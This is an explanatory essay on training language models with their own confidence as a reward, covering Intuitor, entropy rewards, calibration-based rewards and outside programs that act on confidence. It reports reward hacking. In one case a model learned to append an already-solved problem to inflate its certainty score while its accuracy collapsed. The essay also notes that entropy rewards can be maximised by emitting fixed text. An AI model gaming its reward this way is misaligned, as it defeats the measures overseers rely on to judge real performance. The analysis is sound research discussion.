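Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights so that outputs that earned a reward become more likely. In mathematics, the reward usually depends on whether the answer is correct. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, replaced it with the model's own certainty, in a method they call Intuitor. The reward for a solution of n tokens is its self-certainty:

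u = −(1 / (n|V|)) Σ_i Σ_j log(|V| p_ij)

Here |V| is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary, and p_ij is the probability of token j at position i. Self-certainty is 0 if the model assigns every token the same probability at every step, and rises as the probability concentrates on a few tokens. It measures how predictable the model's own text is to the model, which is only indirectly related to whether the answer is right.

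For each problem, the model writes seven solutions, and the training algorithm compares their rewards:

advantage = (u − mean of the seven) / (standard deviation of the seven)

Suppose the seven solutions have self-certainties of 17, 18, 19, 20, 21, 22 and 23. The mean is 20 and the standard deviation is 2, so the advantages run from −1.5 to +1.5. The algorithm makes the tokens of the most certain solution more likely and those of the least certain one less likely.

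Suppose only the two least certain solutions are correct. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one would give those two an advantage of +1.58 each and the other five −0.63 each. Using certainty as the reward would instead discourage both correct solutions and encourage a wrong one the most. The method relies on such cases being uncommon.

A model's confidence often seems to be a useful training signal. Intuitor, which rewards a model for its own confidence, raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters from 67.3% to 79.2% on school mathematics problems. Training on correct answers with the same algorithm raised it to 82.6%. On a programming test not used in training, Intuitor raised accuracy from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training on correct mathematics answers lowered it to 8.5%.

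Some of the gain probably comes from writing more coherent answers in the expected format. A smaller Qwen model, which at first produced repetitive nonsense, went from 0.2% to 71.1% on the same mathematics problems. The larger model scored 81.1% after ten updates, slightly above its score at the end of training.

### The opposite of a reward prediction error

In the mouse model, confidence is part of the predicted value, which the animal subtracts from the reward it receives. Intuitor uses confidence as the reward and has no outcome to compare with a prediction. In the table, a correct choice is worth 1 to the mouse, and "high" and "low" certainty are relative to the language model's other solutions to the same problem.

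| Confidence | Result | Mouse model | Certainty as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| high (0.95) | right | small increase (+0.05) | strengthen |
| low (0.55) | right | larger increase (+0.45) | weaken |
| high (0.95) | wrong | large decrease (−0.95) | strengthen |
| low (0.55) | wrong | smaller decrease (−0.55) | weaken |

Training that rewards certainty treats right and wrong answers the same way, unlike the mouse model. It is closer to the rule proposed for people who learn without feedback, which compares confidence with its recent average. Intuitor compares confidence in a solution with confidence in other attempts at the same problem, so a solution isn't rewarded merely because the problem was easy.

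Prediction errors also get smaller as predictions improve. Intuitor's advantages don't, because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. If the seven self-certainties ran from 19.7 to 20.3 instead of 17 to 23, the advantages would still run from −1.5 to +1.5. A separate penalty limits how far the model drifts from the original, but greater certainty always earns a higher reward.

### From early gains to collapse

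When Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original model to score certainty, it took about 100 updates for the model in training to begin adding an extra, already solved problem to its answers. This raised its score, but its answers became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. The problem did not appear when the scoring model was updated along with the model in training. The model trained this way also became better at giving correct answers higher certainty than wrong ones, although its certainty rose overall.

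A related approach rewards low entropy. The entropy at one token is

H = −Σ_j p_j log p_j

and the reward is −H, added up over the whole answer. The highest possible reward is 0, which a model can earn by writing the same fixed text in reply to every question. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, training this way led to collapse, while Intuitor remained stable.

Intuitor's stability may not last under longer training. *Two is better than one* (2026) reviews later work in which performance rises and then falls as training continues to reward a single internal signal. In the most extreme case, a model that trained itself gave identical outputs whatever the input. When the collapse happens depends on what the model already tended to produce. *No Free Lunch* (2025) tested self-certainty and entropy as rewards and found that they suit base models better than models already trained to follow instructions.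 It attributes this to base models' higher starting entropy, and warns that overconfidence and underconfidence both harm reasoning.

People who learn from their own confidence run a similar risk. Rewarding correct answers doesn't guarantee well-calibrated confidence either. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that this training can also cause entropy to collapse, and that a more severe collapse goes with worse calibration.

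### Rewarding accurate confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) notes that a reward for correct answers alone doesn't penalize guessing. In its alternative, the model states its confidence q along with its answer, and the reward is

R = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.95 earns −0.90, while a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.1 earns −0.01.

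Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right. If it claims complete certainty, its average reward is 0.20. If it states a confidence of 0.6, its average reward is 0.36, the highest possible. In general, the best average reward is the square of the chance of being right, so the model does best by finding answers that are more likely to be right and stating that likelihood accurately.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the penalty must have a limit. Another standard penalty, the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, also favors accurate confidence but has no limit. Under it, a model that accurately reports a 60% chance of being right would earn −0.07 on average. The model could earn 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting a confidence of 0.

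*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports much better calibration with little loss of accuracy, including on kinds of question not seen in training. Unlike Intuitor, its method requires known correct answers during training. It also improves the confidence signal without ensuring that anything uses it. A model could learn to say "0.3" accurately and still give the doubtful answer instead of searching.

### Does an outside consumer count?

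FLARE's program responds to the model's confidence, and the documents it finds change what the model writes next. One argument for counting this as use is that an animal uses a confidence signal even if one brain region only estimates confidence and passes it on, while another decides how long to wait. FLARE's program could play the role of the second region. A second argument is that people usually deal with the whole system, so whether it checks a doubtful claim matters more to them than which part triggers the check.

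The argument against counting this as the model's own use of confidence is that engineers connected low probability to searching. They decided what a low probability should mean, set the threshold, and could replace the signal with features of the question. Without the program, the same model might state the same doubtful claim and never search. Sun and colleagues' remedy for unnecessary tool calls also relies on an outside program, which reads a probe and begins the model's reply with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool." This cut tool calls by 38% with a 1.7-point loss of accuracy, but the improvement came from the program's use of the probe, because the model alone had not used the same information to make better decisions.

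Both arguments can be right because they are about different systems, as in the case of a company that screens a model's answers with a probe. The combined system is confident in the narrow sense, but only the model's own behavior can show that the model itself is confident in that sense. Its behavior gives weak evidence of this, since models ask for help more often when they are less confident.

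Confidence used in training affects a model's answers less directly. Developers usually fix a model's weights before releasing it. After Intuitor's training ends, nothing calculates self-certainty or compares seven solutions, so deleting the self-certainty formula wouldn't change the model's answers. The model's certainty during training shaped its weights, but its certainty about a new question doesn't change them. A mouse keeps learning during the task, so its confidence on one trial can still affect its next choice.

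Training could instead build into the network a mechanism that uses its confidence signal. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the model's uncertainty in the reward for its decisions about tools. You et al. trained three models to ask for help when doing so would raise the expected score. On new questions, training shrank the gap between the models' scores and the scores they would have earned by always making the best choice by 59–87%. But the models became less consistent across combinations of accuracy and penalty for asking that made help equally valuable. In one model, training with mismatched conditions still shrank the gap by 56%, compared with 80% for the main method, so much of the improvement did not require learning to weigh the penalty. To test whether such training creates an internal mechanism that uses confidence,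 an experimenter could lower the trained model's confidence signal, leave the question and the penalty unchanged, and check whether the model asks for help more often.
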